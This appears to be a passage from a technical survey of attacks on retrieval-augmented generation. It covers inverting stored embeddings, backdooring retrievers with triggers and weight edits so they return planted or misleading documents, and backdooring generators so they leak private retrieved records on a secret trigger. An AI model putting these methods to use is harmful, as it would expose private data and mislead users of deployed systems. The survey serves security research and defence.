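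*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a method that aims to recover a text's content rather than its exact wording. It doesn't need a new inverter for each encoder. An ordinary language model proposes next words, the attacker embeds each extended text, and the search keeps the texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. The attacker then repeats the search, starting from the best result. A separate model, trained once on inversions from a single retriever, combines the attempts into a final text.

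ZSinvert recovered roughly half the words of 32-token passages from the embeddings of four open retrievers, including the 1.5-billion-parameter GTE-Qwen2. Its reconstruction of a sentence about a 45-foot tree that costs about $450 to remove was worded differently but had both numbers right.

GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructed openings of real emails from the energy company Enron leaked some information about the original. A reconstruction could pass by revealing only the email's subject, so the figure suggests that an attacker could recover topics and some names, but it doesn't show that an attacker could read most of the emails.

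### Newer models and longer chunks

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, retrained Vec2Text for two commercial models and for GTR-base. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters and allowed only five rounds of correction. Exact recovery ranged from 10% to 47% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 7% to 32% for Mistral's mistral-embed, and 6% to 15% for GTR-base. The closed models leaked more than the open one in all five kinds of text. Short questions about health were the easiest to recover, perhaps because many share the same phrases. These results come from one training run per model, and the study did not test recent open retrievers.

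Much less is known about chunks of realistic length. Open WebUI's default chunk of 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, about twice the length of the longest texts in the Vec2Text and ZSinvert experiments. Vec2Text's accuracy fell steeply with length, while ZSinvert's word overlap stayed near 50 from 16 to 128 tokens on Contriever. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) tested an attack that could generate up to 250 tokens and recovered almost nothing, but noise had been deliberately added to the vectors, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary embeddings.

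An embedding vector can hold enough information to encode a whole chunk of text. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so a 1,000-character chunk needs roughly 1,000 bits, while a vector of 768 32-bit numbers holds 24,576. How much of the wording the encoder preserves is an open question, because it is trained only for search.

Some retrievers, such as ColBERTv2, store a vector for every token, which gives an attacker much more information. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) extends inversion to indexes that store many vectors for each page image.

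### Inversion without the original encoder

An attacker can't embed guesses with an operator's private model, but a leak may include some texts along with their vectors. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, used such pairs to build a surrogate from a public encoder and a small added layer, which they trained to reproduce the leaked vectors. They then used the surrogate to produce more training pairs for an inverter.

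With 8,000 leaked pairs, the attack achieved about 77% of the score it would have reached with the real encoder's vectors, and with 2,000 it achieved about half. The choice of public encoder changed the result by less than two percentage points. On the opening sentences of clinical notes, the attack recovered 99% of patients' ages and 79% of diseases, compared with 8% and 19% for an inverter trained on the leaked pairs alone. It also recovered 99% of patients' sexes, but the simpler inverter recovered 95%. These sentences follow a rigid pattern, and the method did worse on longer, more varied news text. *ALGEN* (2025) further reduces the number of leaked pairs needed by learning a linear map from the victim's vectors to those of a model for which the attacker already has an inverter.

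*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that uses no pairs of texts and embeddings. It is an exception to Raelijohn and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their review, that inversion needs either the encoder or leaked pairs. Vec2vec works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns, even though their coordinates are incompatible.

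The attacker starts with vectors from the unknown model and vectors from a known model, computed on different texts. Vec2vec trains networks to translate between the two spaces under three main constraints. Translated vectors must be indistinguishable from real ones in the target space, a vector translated there and back must match the original, and vectors that were close together must stay close. The attacker can then apply any inversion method designed for the known model to the translated vectors.

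For Wikipedia passages, 82% to 100% of translated vectors were closer to their true counterparts than to any of 8,191 others. For emails, a standard inversion method applied to the translated vectors revealed some information about up to 80% of a sample of 50, depending on the pair of models.

The attack needs many vectors from the unknown model. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million vectors, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000, so a company archive of a few thousand chunks would probably be too small. The experiments gave the attacker the unknown model's vectors for a million Wikipedia passages before testing the attack on emails or medical records. A real attacker would have only the vectors of the stolen documents, which may be harder to match with public text.

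### How much open weights add

| Attack | Access to the victim's encoder | What else must leak | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Queries | Nothing | 92% of 32-token texts recovered exactly (GTR-base) |
| ZSinvert | Queries | Nothing | About half the words of short passages |
| Surrogate (Huang and colleagues) | None | Thousands of text–vector pairs | 79% of diseases in formulaic clinical sentences |
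| vec2vec | None | Tens of thousands of other vectors | Topics and some content |

None of these attacks uses gradients, so an attacker can run them through a paid API that returns vectors. Open weights mainly make them cheaper and harder to detect. ZSinvert embeds about 28,000 partial texts in each pass over a 32-token passage, or about 250,000 over nine passes, which takes 90 seconds on one graphics card. At the 2023 API price, this would cost about 40 cents, which is trivial for a few chosen vectors but adds up to $40,000 for 100,000 chunks. An API provider could also notice the traffic or retire the model, whereas a downloaded copy works indefinitely and leaves no record elsewhere.

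The difference is much larger when the alternative is a private model with no API. Jha and colleagues tried to identify diseases in medical records by comparing each record's embedding with those of 2,673 disease descriptions. With the correct encoder, the ten closest descriptions included a correct one for 76% to 100% of records. With vec2vec translations between models built on different base networks, the rate was 9% to 36%. A private encoder therefore offers some protection, but a leak of a few thousand texts paired with their embeddings could remove much of it.

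### Noise and rounding

The simplest defence is to add random noise to each number in the stored embeddings. Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 lowered a common measure of search quality by only 2%, while Vec2Text's score for matching short word sequences fell from 80 to 10 out of 100. But they had trained Vec2Text on embeddings without noise. ZSinvert, which needs no such training, recovered about as many words at this noise level as without noise.

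If a vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1, noise of 0.01 in each number adds a random vector of length 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The noisy vector still has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the original, which is enough both for search and for an attacker who ranks guesses by similarity. Noise of 0.1 reduces the cosine similarity to about 0.34. This noise level roughly halved ZSinvert's word overlap on most of the retrievers, but it also made search useless.

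Rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits, like adding a small amount of noise, can disrupt Vec2Text with little effect on search. Seputis and colleagues found almost no loss of search quality on five datasets, while Vec2Text's score fell by between a quarter and two thirds. However, they didn't retrain the inverter on rounded vectors, which an attacker with the public encoder could easily do.

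### Secret transformations

A secret rotation hides stored vectors from an inverter trained on the public model, though it can't stop poisoning. It fails if the attacker learns the rotation. *Ghost Vectors* scored the recovered text with ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.073 for rotated vectors. It rose to 0.215, about the same as with no defence, once the attacker had taken the key from the server's configuration files and reversed the rotation.

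The attacker can also work out the key. If each stored vector is *y* = *Wx*, where *x* is the original vector and the key *W* is a 768 × 768 matrix, the attacker can solve for *W* from 768 known pairs whose original vectors are linearly independent. Public weights let the attacker compute *x* for any document they already have, such as a brochure or a text they planted, but they still have to know which stored vector belongs to it. *SHARD* (2026) tested this attack and concluded that a rotation is useful only while the attacker has no such pairs. Even then, the rotation may not be enough, since *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) points out that methods for aligning spaces without pairs also apply to transformed vectors.

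More complicated transformations measurably worsen retrieval. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reduced Vec2Text's ROUGE-L from 77 to around 20 out of 100 and lost about 1% of the relevant documents among the top 300 results. That figure doesn't show the loss at the top of the ranking, which matters more because a generator usually receives only three to five chunks. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes CAPRISE, which lets a server compare a question with the stored vectors while hiding how those vectors relate to one another. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), a system using CAPRISE must fetch between 108 and 571 candidates to reliably recover the true top ten.

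### Encryption

Ordinary encryption doesn't reduce search quality, but it protects against only some kinds of theft. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* found that the major vendors encrypt at most disks and network traffic. This protects the vectors on a stolen disk, but they are still readable in memory and through the query interface, so an attacker with a stolen password can download them.

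Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Ranking encrypted scores is slow, so *GoldenRetriever* (2026) selects every document above a similarity threshold instead of the top *k*. It reports search quality comparable to unencrypted search and much shorter delays than encrypted ranking. The protection fails if the attacker also obtains the decryption key.

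Some encrypted search systems also let the server see which records each query returns. *More Than You Expect!* (2026) exploits this information, since records that are often returned together probably concern similar subjects, even if the server can't read them.

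## Changing a retriever's weights before it is deployed

An attacker can plant documents or invert stolen vectors using the public retriever as its developers released it. An attacker can also alter the retriever so that it misranks documents for certain questions, then publish the altered version for companies to install. The altered retriever must still work normally for nearly every other question, because a company that sees poor search results will look for a different model.

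### How training ties questions to passages

Developers train a retriever on questions paired with passages that answer them. Each training step also includes negatives, which are passages that don't answer the question. Contrastive training adjusts the weights so that a question scores higher with its own passage than with the negatives. For a question *q* and its passage *p*, the loss is

ℓ(*q*, *p*) = −log [ e^(*s*(*q*, *p*)/τ) / Σ e^(*s*(*q*, *d*)/τ) ]

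The sum runs over *p* and all the negatives, so the fraction is the right passage's share of the total. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in score affect that share.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and a question about a company's support address scores 0.8 with the right page, 0.7 with a page about billing and 0.3 with a page about parking. The three exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 20, so the right page has 73% of the total and the loss is 0.32. Training changes each score in proportion to the gap between the page's share and its ideal share, which is 100% for the right page and zero for the others. The gap is 27 percentage points for the right page and the billing page, but only half a point for the parking page. Almost all the learning in this step therefore comes from separating the right page from the billing page. A wrong page that is easy to confuse with the right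 one, like the billing page, is called a hard negative.

Nothing in the formula checks whether *p* really answers *q*. If an attacker labels the parking page as the right one, the loss starts at 5.3 instead of 0.32, and training raises that page's score until it comes first. An attacker who did only this would risk damaging the rest of the retriever, so the usual objective has two terms:

*L* = *L*clean + λ · *L*attack

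*L*clean is the loss on ordinary pairs. *L*attack is the loss on the attacker's pairs, which match chosen questions, or any question containing a trigger, with the attacker's documents. A higher λ makes the backdoor more reliable but puts less emphasis on normal ranking. Training can make both losses small at once because they apply to different inputs, and a network with 100 million or more weights has enough capacity to treat a few unusual questions differently.

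### Fine-tuning and editing

Fine-tuning reduces this combined loss over thousands of examples and can change every weight in the model. It suits a trigger that has to work in any question. Model editing, which researchers developed to correct individual facts in language models without retraining them, is more suitable when the attacker has a list of known questions. It calculates a small change for particular inputs, usually in a few layers.

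Many edits have low rank, which means that the change to a layer's weight matrix *W* is the product of two thin matrices, as in LoRA:

Δ*W* = *UV*ᵀ

In a rank-8 edit to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, *U* and *V* each have 1,024 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% of the 1,048,576 in the full matrix.

Few numbers are needed to specify the edit, *UV*ᵀ, but it generally changes every entry of the matrix. For an input *x*, the layer's output changes by *U*(*V*ᵀ*x*), which is zero if *x* is perpendicular to all eight columns of *V*. A random vector in 1,024 dimensions has, on average, 0.8% of its squared length in any eight chosen directions, so the edit barely changes the layer's output for such an input.

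The simplest edit has rank 1. To add a vector *r* to the layer's output for an input *k*, the attacker can use Δ*W* = *rk*ᵀ/(*k* · *k*). For another input with the same norm, the change is *r* multiplied by the cosine between that input and *k*. A reworded version of the target question with a cosine of 0.9 gets 90% of the change, and an unrelated question with a cosine of 0.1 gets 10%.

Inputs inside a real network aren't random, and even unrelated questions can overlap considerably, so an edit needs its own version of *L*clean. Dai and colleagues measured how several ways of altering Contriever affected recall, the share of relevant passages among the first 100 results. The original model's recall on Natural Questions was 77%.

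| Change to the retriever | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Low-rank edit with a term that holds question vectors in place | −1.1 |
| Low-rank edit without that term | −67.2 |
| Direct fine-tuning to maximise similarity | −73.5 |
| Direct fine-tuning with a contrastive loss | −12.2 |

Making an edit low-rank does little by itself to protect normal behaviour, since an edit without the preserving term did almost as much damage as the crudest fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also be done without much damage. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) fine-tuned retrievers on 27,500 ordinary examples and about 2,750 malicious ones. In their main experiment, answer quality on ordinary questions changed by less than two points out of 100. The studies used different measures, but together they suggest that the effort put into preserving normal behaviour matters more than the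 choice between fine-tuning and editing.

### Backdoors from 2024

TrojanRAG used contrastive training to link triggers, which could be particular tokens or broader meanings, to malicious passages. In the same year, Clop and Teglia built a backdoor triggered by a topic. According to Xu and colleagues, questions about that topic made the retriever return a fixed document containing instructions for the generator.

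Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used grammatical mistakes as the trigger, so that users would activate the backdoor by accident. Their attacker contaminates the training data and never handles the weights. They introduced mistakes into both the question and its correct passage in 20% of the training pairs, which taught the retriever to match questions containing mistakes with passages that also contain them. They then planted 10,000 passages with mistakes in a corpus of 21 million (0.048%).

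Across five datasets, at least one planted passage reached the top five results for 9% to 52% of ungrammatical questions, compared with 0.3% to 1.5% of grammatical ones. The main comparison doesn't include an uncontaminated retriever on ungrammatical questions, so it doesn't show how often one would return the same passages.

The top-five rate depended heavily on the choice of negatives. On one dataset, it was 12.5% when training mixed hard negatives with passages from other questions in the same batch, and 59.9% with hard negatives alone. Long and colleagues attribute this to the other questions' passages, some of which contain mistakes. When such a passage serves as a negative, training pushes it away from the ungrammatical question and weakens the backdoor. Hard negatives came mostly from clean text, so they did not have this effect. However, training only on hard negatives also made the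 backdoor easier to notice, because the retriever returned planted passages for 14.5% of correct questions.

An attacker who republishes an open retriever can choose the training objective, run the training and test the result before release, which gives them more control than an attacker who poisons someone else's training set.

### CAREAttack and a hundred chosen questions

The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study can change the retriever's weights before it is deployed but can't alter the generator. Their method, CAREAttack, edits the retriever so that it returns the attacker's passages for a batch of chosen questions. In the experiments, the attacker planted five passages in the corpus for each of 100 questions, and all five supported the same false answer to that question.

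For the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, CAREAttack changes one matrix in each of three late layers, which together hold 1.58% of the model's weights. (This figure counts the entries changed, while the 1.6% in the rank-8 example counts the numbers needed to specify an edit.) For each question, the attacker records the vector *k* that enters the matrix. They then calculate a change *r* in the output that would bring the question closer to the planted passages and move it away from the strongest genuine ones. With all the *k* vectors as the columns of *K* and all the *r* vectors as the columns of *R*, the edit minimises

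‖Δ*WK* − *R*‖² + μ‖Δ*W*‖²

The first term makes the edit produce the desired changes, and the second keeps the edit small. This problem has an exact solution, so the attacker can calculate it without a training loop.

Two questions may produce similar inputs but need opposing changes, which would partly cancel out. CAREAttack puts such questions in different groups, calculates an edit for each group, and removes the opposing components before adding the edits together. A short round of training then moves the rankings for a sample of other questions back towards the original retriever's. Editing for 100 questions took about 36 minutes on one graphics card, not counting this training.

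The table gives the average number of planted passages among the top five results, so the maximum is 5.

| Method | Qwen3, MS MARCO | Qwen3, Natural Questions | BGE-M3, MS MARCO | BGE-M3, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages, original retriever | 1.87 | 2.65 | 2.41 | 3.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.09 | 4.57 | 4.04 | 4.62 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 4.29 | 4.53 | 4.68 | 4.84 |
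| LoRA fine-tuning | 4.41 | 4.66 | 3.81 | 4.85 |
| MEMIT, an earlier editing method | 4.86 | 4.90 | 4.80 | 4.87 |
| CAREAttack | 4.84 | 4.93 | 4.89 | 4.90 |

On HotpotQA, the original retrievers already returned 4.72 and 4.87 planted passages, which left little room for improvement.

An attacker gains less by altering the weights than the rise from 1.87 to 4.84 on MS MARCO suggests. Black-box PoisonedRAG, which puts the question in front of each planted passage, reaches 4.09 with the original retriever, which accounts for three-quarters of the increase. CAREAttack adds between 0.06 and 0.55 passages over the better version of PoisonedRAG in each column.

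CAREAttack's clearer advantage is that the planted text can read naturally. In one example, for a question about whether two kinds of American retirement account are the same, white-box PoisonedRAG's passages opened with strings of code fragments, while CAREAttack got the same false claims retrieved as ordinary prose.

CAREAttack's elaborate handling of conflicts gains little over MEMIT, which calculates one edit for the whole batch. Its effect on other questions was mixed. Liu and colleagues measured this effect as the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five. On Natural Questions, CAREAttack reduced the change from 0.082 to 0.002 for Qwen3 but increased it from 0.008 to 0.020 for BGE-M3. Because the measure compares two averages, improvements on some questions can hide losses on others.

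Better retrieval of the planted passages led the generators to give the attacker's answer more often. On MS MARCO, Mistral-7B gave that answer to 3% of questions with a clean corpus, 47% with the planted passages and the original retriever, and 93% with the planted passages and the edited retriever. For LLaMA-7B, the rates were 5%, 29% and 78%. Both generators date from 2023, and the prompt asked for concise answers, a request that made attacks more successful in the system-prompt study by Dai and colleagues. The test left out PoisonedRAG, so it doesn't show how many of these false answers an attacker could have produced without editing the retriever.

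### DisarmRAG and generators that check their sources

A generator can reject a false claim even when every retrieved passage repeats it. DisarmRAG tries to overcome this by planting a document meant to weaken the generator's checking, alongside false passages like those in PoisonedRAG. An ordinary retriever would not normally return this document because it is unrelated to the user's question, so the attacker edits the retriever's weights to make it return the document for the chosen question.

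Dai and colleagues assume that the attacker can publish a retriever and add documents to the corpus, but can't see the operator's instructions or query the deployed generator. The attacker trains a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the gradient for one question-document pair and outputs the matrices *U* and *V* of a low-rank edit. Training this network for a single question takes under six minutes, and applying the edit takes about 2.5 seconds.

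The attack term is a contrastive loss that pulls the vectors of the question and the planted document together. The preserving term penalises any movement of the question's vector, so training mostly moves the document's vector. This makes sense because moving the question's vector could also take it away from the false passages that the attacker wants retrieved alongside the document. Moving the document's vector does little visible harm, since users have no reason to search for that document.

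On Natural Questions with Contriever, GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time. Three of the other five generators did so more than 90% of the time, and the remaining two did so 80% and 82% of the time. Success rates were lower on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, ranging from 65% to 89% across all six generators and two versions of Contriever.

These results come from editing a separate copy of the retriever for each of the 100 test questions. An attacker who publishes one checkpoint would have to combine all the edits in it, which makes the attack less effective and disrupts normal search more.

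| Questions targeted by one edit | Success, Natural Questions | Success, HotpotQA | Success, MS MARCO | Change in recall, Natural Questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 84% | 87% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 90% | 83% | 86% | −1.4 |
| 10 | 84% | 81% | 84% | −1.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 79% | 83% | −3.4 |
| 25 | 78% | 78% | 83% | −3.6 |

A success rate of about 80% on 25 questions would still be serious for a company whose customers mostly ask the same few questions. The attack also worked on reworded questions, with success staying between 81% and 85% when GPT-4o mini reworded each one in five ways, as the rank-1 example would suggest for questions with similar vectors.

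Much of DisarmRAG's advantage comes from the extra document. White-box PoisonedRAG, which lacks it, succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions. When Dai and colleagues used GASLITE to get the extra document retrieved, the success rate reached 83% with an unaltered retriever. Editing the retriever instead raised the rate to 94% and removed the need for GASLITE's conspicuous optimised text.

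Attacks that fine-tuned the retriever succeeded less often in the same study. TrojanRAG succeeded at most 65% of the time, and direct contrastive fine-tuning at most 85%. When TrojanRAG targeted only the false passages, it succeeded 41% or 42% of the time. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded more often, at 48%, and it already filled the results with false passages without altering the retriever.

### Harm over a trusted corpus

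The CAREAttack and DisarmRAG experiments relied on planted documents. Xu and colleagues showed that an altered retriever can also do harm when the corpus is fully trusted and the attacker can't modify it.

One experiment used agentic search, in which a language model writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and retrieved three Wikipedia passages per search. In each round, the retriever received the user's original question along with the agent's latest query, so a trigger in the question always reached the retriever, however the agent worded its own query.

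The attacker supplies the altered retriever but does not control the deployed agent or the corpus. The attacker needs to know roughly what the corpus contains, because the training targets are documents from it.

In the basic version of the attack, the altered retriever hides useful evidence. For each training question with the trigger, Xu and colleagues chose one of the passages the original retriever ranked lowest and trained the altered version to rank it first. They made a separate retriever for each of three triggers (two common words and a symbol) and tested each retriever on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The table gives the results for one of the words. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

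| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | Altered, no trigger | Altered, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever-MS | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever-MS | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

Across all three triggers, F1 was 18.8 to 30.9 points lower when the trigger was present. F1 fell more on HotpotQA, probably because its questions require facts from several passages. The agent still answered some questions correctly, perhaps because it could answer them without retrieved evidence or found useful evidence in a later round.

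Inserting a word into a question could lower F1 even with an unaltered retriever. Xu and colleagues therefore also used sets of 90 questions that already contained the trigger word. On the same questions, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the altered retrievers than with the originals.

The test also shows that the attacker doesn't have to send any queries, because ordinary users' questions sometimes contain the trigger word. It appears in 0.8% of TriviaQA questions and 3% of those in MuSiQue, another question set. At those rates, a service answering 10,000 questions a day would receive 80 to 300 that contain the trigger.

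### Promoting a genuine document

In a second version, the retriever keeps returning one document already in the corpus. Xu and colleagues chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral. With the trigger, the article appeared in the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of questions. Without the trigger, it appeared for at most 2.7%.

The article is factually correct and was irrelevant to the questions in the published examples, yet F1 fell by 22 to 30 points. In one example, the agent correctly named the US president's helicopter as Marine One when the trigger was absent. With the trigger, it answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name in the cathedral article. A few selected examples can't establish how often the agent copied its answer from the promoted document.

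The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could obtain a particular false answer in this way. If the corpus is trusted, the attacker can promote only what it already contains. That may be enough for the attacker's purposes if the corpus includes an outdated page with an old support address, or a product page that the attacker wants customers to see. The study didn't test either case.

### Making searches longer

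The third version makes the agent keep searching. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on records of earlier searches to score how strongly a passage was associated with the agent stopping. They then trained the retriever to favour passages with low scores whenever the trigger was present.

At the strongest setting, the average number of searches per question rose by 78% on HotpotQA, from 2.2 to 4.0, and by 88% on TriviaQA, from 1.5 to 2.9. The text the agent had to process grew by 81% and 87%, and the time to finish rose by 80% and 126%. Despite the extra searching, F1 fell by 29 and 24 points.

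This makes each affected question more expensive, but the agent does not loop endlessly. It never made more than 33 of the 100 searches it was allowed, and fewer than 1% of triggered questions exceeded the limit on text length. If the trigger appears in 3% of questions, doubling the cost of those questions raises the total bill by only about 3%. To cause a large increase, the attacker would need to choose a more common trigger or send many triggered questions themselves.

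The average search also became 35% to 59% longer when the retriever only promoted the cathedral article, although its training objective didn't reward longer searches. An agent that doesn't find what it needs tends to search again, so a retriever that hides evidence can increase costs even if the attacker only wanted wrong answers.

These attacks depend partly on how the search system handles the user's question. If the system sent the retriever only the agent's new query, a trigger in the user's question could be missing from that query. Rewriting questions before searching might also remove the trigger, although a trigger that is a common word could survive the rewriting or be introduced by it. The experiments also used only one agent, which had 7 billion parameters. A stronger agent might recognise irrelevant passages more often, but it would still lack the evidence that the retriever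 did not return.

### Comparing the attacks

The studies start from different baselines, so the sizes of their reported effects aren't directly comparable.

| Attack | What activates it | Planted documents in the experiments | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical mistakes | 10,000 | Correct questions on the same altered retriever |
| CAREAttack | 100 chosen questions | Five per question | Original retriever, with the planted passages already in the corpus |
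| DisarmRAG | Chosen questions | False passages and one further document | Poisoning attacks on an unaltered retriever |
| Backdoor in the Loop | A word or symbol in the question | None | Questions without the trigger on the same altered retriever |

CAREAttack could in principle promote passages already in the corpus, and Liu and colleagues include this in their threat model. But all their reported results use inserted passages, so they don't show how well the edit works when the attacker can use only existing text.

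An attacker who can plant documents already has effective methods that don't require changing the retriever. In the tests of CAREAttack and DisarmRAG, altering the weights brought a modest further gain and allowed the planted text to look more natural. An attacker who can't write to the corpus can't use those other methods, and altering the retriever may be the only way to influence what the generator reads. Public weights therefore help attackers most against systems whose documents are best protected, provided the operator installs the altered file.

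## Changing a generator's weights to leak retrieved documents

An altered retriever can change which documents the generator reads. An altered generator can reveal those documents to whoever is asking the question.

The attacker fine-tunes a public generator, or trains an adapter for it, and publishes the result as a model for some useful task, such as answering medical questions. A company installs it and connects it to private files. The attacker later opens the company's chatbot like any other user and asks a question containing a secret trigger. The retriever finds the most relevant private chunks, the software adds them to the prompt as usual, and the generator outputs their contents instead of an answer.

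The publisher doesn't need access to the corpus or the retriever, because the company's own software passes the private documents to the generator. The publisher only needs someone to install the model and a way to send it questions. Phantom, the planted-document attack described earlier, can also make a generator disclose retrieved passages, but the attacker in Chaudhari and colleagues' study must be able to write to the corpus.

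### Training two behaviours into one model

Each training example contains some documents, a question and a target output. In a benign example, the target is a normal answer. In a poisoned example, the question also contains the trigger, and the target is the content of the documents. As with a backdoored retriever, fine-tuning combines a loss on the benign examples with a loss on the poisoned ones:

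*L* = Σ −log *P*(answer | documents, question) + Σ −log *P*(document content | documents, question, trigger)

Both kinds of example contain similar documents and questions, so both losses can be small only if the trigger determines which kind of output the model produces.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's documents to train the generator. They can use documents from a public collection or have a language model write them. The documents differ from one training example to the next, so memorising one doesn't help with the others. The generator learns to reproduce whatever appears in the part of the prompt that holds retrieved documents, including documents the attacker has never seen.

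### The first demonstration

*Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the first attack that extracts a RAG system's documents through a backdoor in the generator. The attacker adds poisoned examples to a dataset that someone else uses to fine-tune the generator.

The attack poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for three generators, each of which was then connected to a medical library that included 23.9 million PubMed articles. It counted as successful on a question if the output disclosed at least one of the three retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of medical questions, the success rate was 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Qwen2.5 7B and 94% for Gemma 2B. Llama's average was lower because it leaked documents for only 31% of the questions in one set, compared with about 99% in the other three.

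Even with only 3% poisoned data, Llama leaked documents for 98% of the questions in one set. Its accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions was 51.2%, compared with 52.8% for the benign model.

The backdoor also made the generator easier to exploit, even for people who don't know about it. Peng and colleagues tested three published requests that any user could send to make a chatbot repeat the text in its prompt. None contained the trigger. On one set of questions, the requests succeeded at most 1% of the time with the original Gemma and 16% to 19% of the time with the backdoored version. A Gemma fine-tuned on clean data leaked documents at most 0.6% of the time, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the increase. Peng and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples strengthened a general tendency to repeat retrieved text.

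### RAGLeak

*RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the attack designed to be harder to notice. The leaked text need not resemble the original documents, so a filter that looks for copied passages can miss it. The attacker trains and publishes the generator, knows nothing about the victim's retriever or corpus, and can only send queries to the finished system.

The tests used 2,000 queries each for medical dialogues, Enron emails and Python code. The generator received the top three documents for each query. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

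| Generator | Medical dialogues | Company emails | Source code | Source code, benign generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 100% | 73% | 87% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 61% | 88% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 91% | 58% | 86% | 40% |

On queries without the trigger, the backdoored generators performed almost as well as benign ones. Their scores for similarity to the reference answers changed by at most 0.03, on scales where 1 is a perfect match. The backdoor largely survived further fine-tuning on clean data.

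Between 80% and 86% of queries retrieved the same three documents with the trigger as without it, so the attacker can choose what to steal by asking about it in ordinary words.

Each successful query can reveal much more than the answer requires. In one example, the user asked for the dates of a golf tournament. The normal answer gave only the dates. The retrieved email also contained several people's email addresses, a street address and phone numbers, and the triggered output included most of these.

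### What counts as a successful extraction

Chen and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the recovered text had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the retrieved documents. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that sequence has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the score is usually calculated as 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

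Suppose a record reads "Patient Ana Ruiz takes 20 mg twice daily for high blood pressure", and the attacker recovers "Patient Ann Reese takes 40 mg once daily for high blood pressure". The texts have 12 words each and share eight in the same order, so the score is 16/24, or 0.67. This would count as a success even though the name, the dose and the frequency are all wrong. But if an attacker recovered a name and phone number, four words in total, from a 200-word email, the score would be 0.04, and the measure would miss a serious leak.

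The published examples contain errors of this kind. The recovered golf email spelled only two of the seven email addresses in its header correctly, although a reader could guess some of the others. In a medical example, "twice daily" became "three daily". The success rates therefore measure how often the attacker recovered much of the text, but not how often every sensitive detail was right.

The measure has a different problem with code, where a correct answer often resembles the code that the retriever found. The benign generators passed the threshold on 40% to 44% of code queries without any attack, and in one example the normal answer was identical to a retrieved function. The 87% for Qwen therefore overstates how often the backdoor caused a leak. If every query that passed with the benign generator also passed with the trigger, the backdoor accounted for the other 43 percentage points,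 or about 77% of the queries that would otherwise have failed. On the medical dialogues and emails, the benign generators passed at most 1% of the time, so those results need almost no correction.

### How far the RAGLeak results carry

RAGLeak poisoned 40% of the fine-tuning set, a far larger share than the 2024 attack. When Chen and colleagues varied this share, most of the attack's improvement had occurred by 20% to 40%, and large shares made ordinary answers worse. A publisher who controls the training can easily use 40%, but an attacker who can only contribute to someone else's dataset would find it much harder to poison that much unnoticed.

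The main experiments used generators with about 3 billion parameters, and additional experiments used generators with 1.5 to 8 billion. The attack's success didn't decline with size in the Qwen family. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 leaked emails on 79% of queries and code on 97%, both higher than the 3-billion version. The attack also worked on Qwen3.5 4B, a 2026 model. These results give no reason to expect the attack to fail on larger generators, since capable models can easily reproduce text from a prompt, but the study tested none above 8 billion parameters.

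### Backdoored adapters

An attacker can also publish a backdoor as an adapter instead of a whole generator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* that an adapter for Llama 2 7B takes up about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model. They added poisoned examples equal to 1% or 2% of the ordinary training data for a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter. When users asked about one company, the altered adapters mentioned a different one in 85% and 92.5% of answers. Scores on the adapters' intended tasks hardly changed.

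Adapters made specifically for RAG already exist. As examples of a component that operators now download, Chen and colleagues give IBM's Granite adapters, one of which generates citations for retrieved documents. They don't suggest that IBM's files are unsafe.

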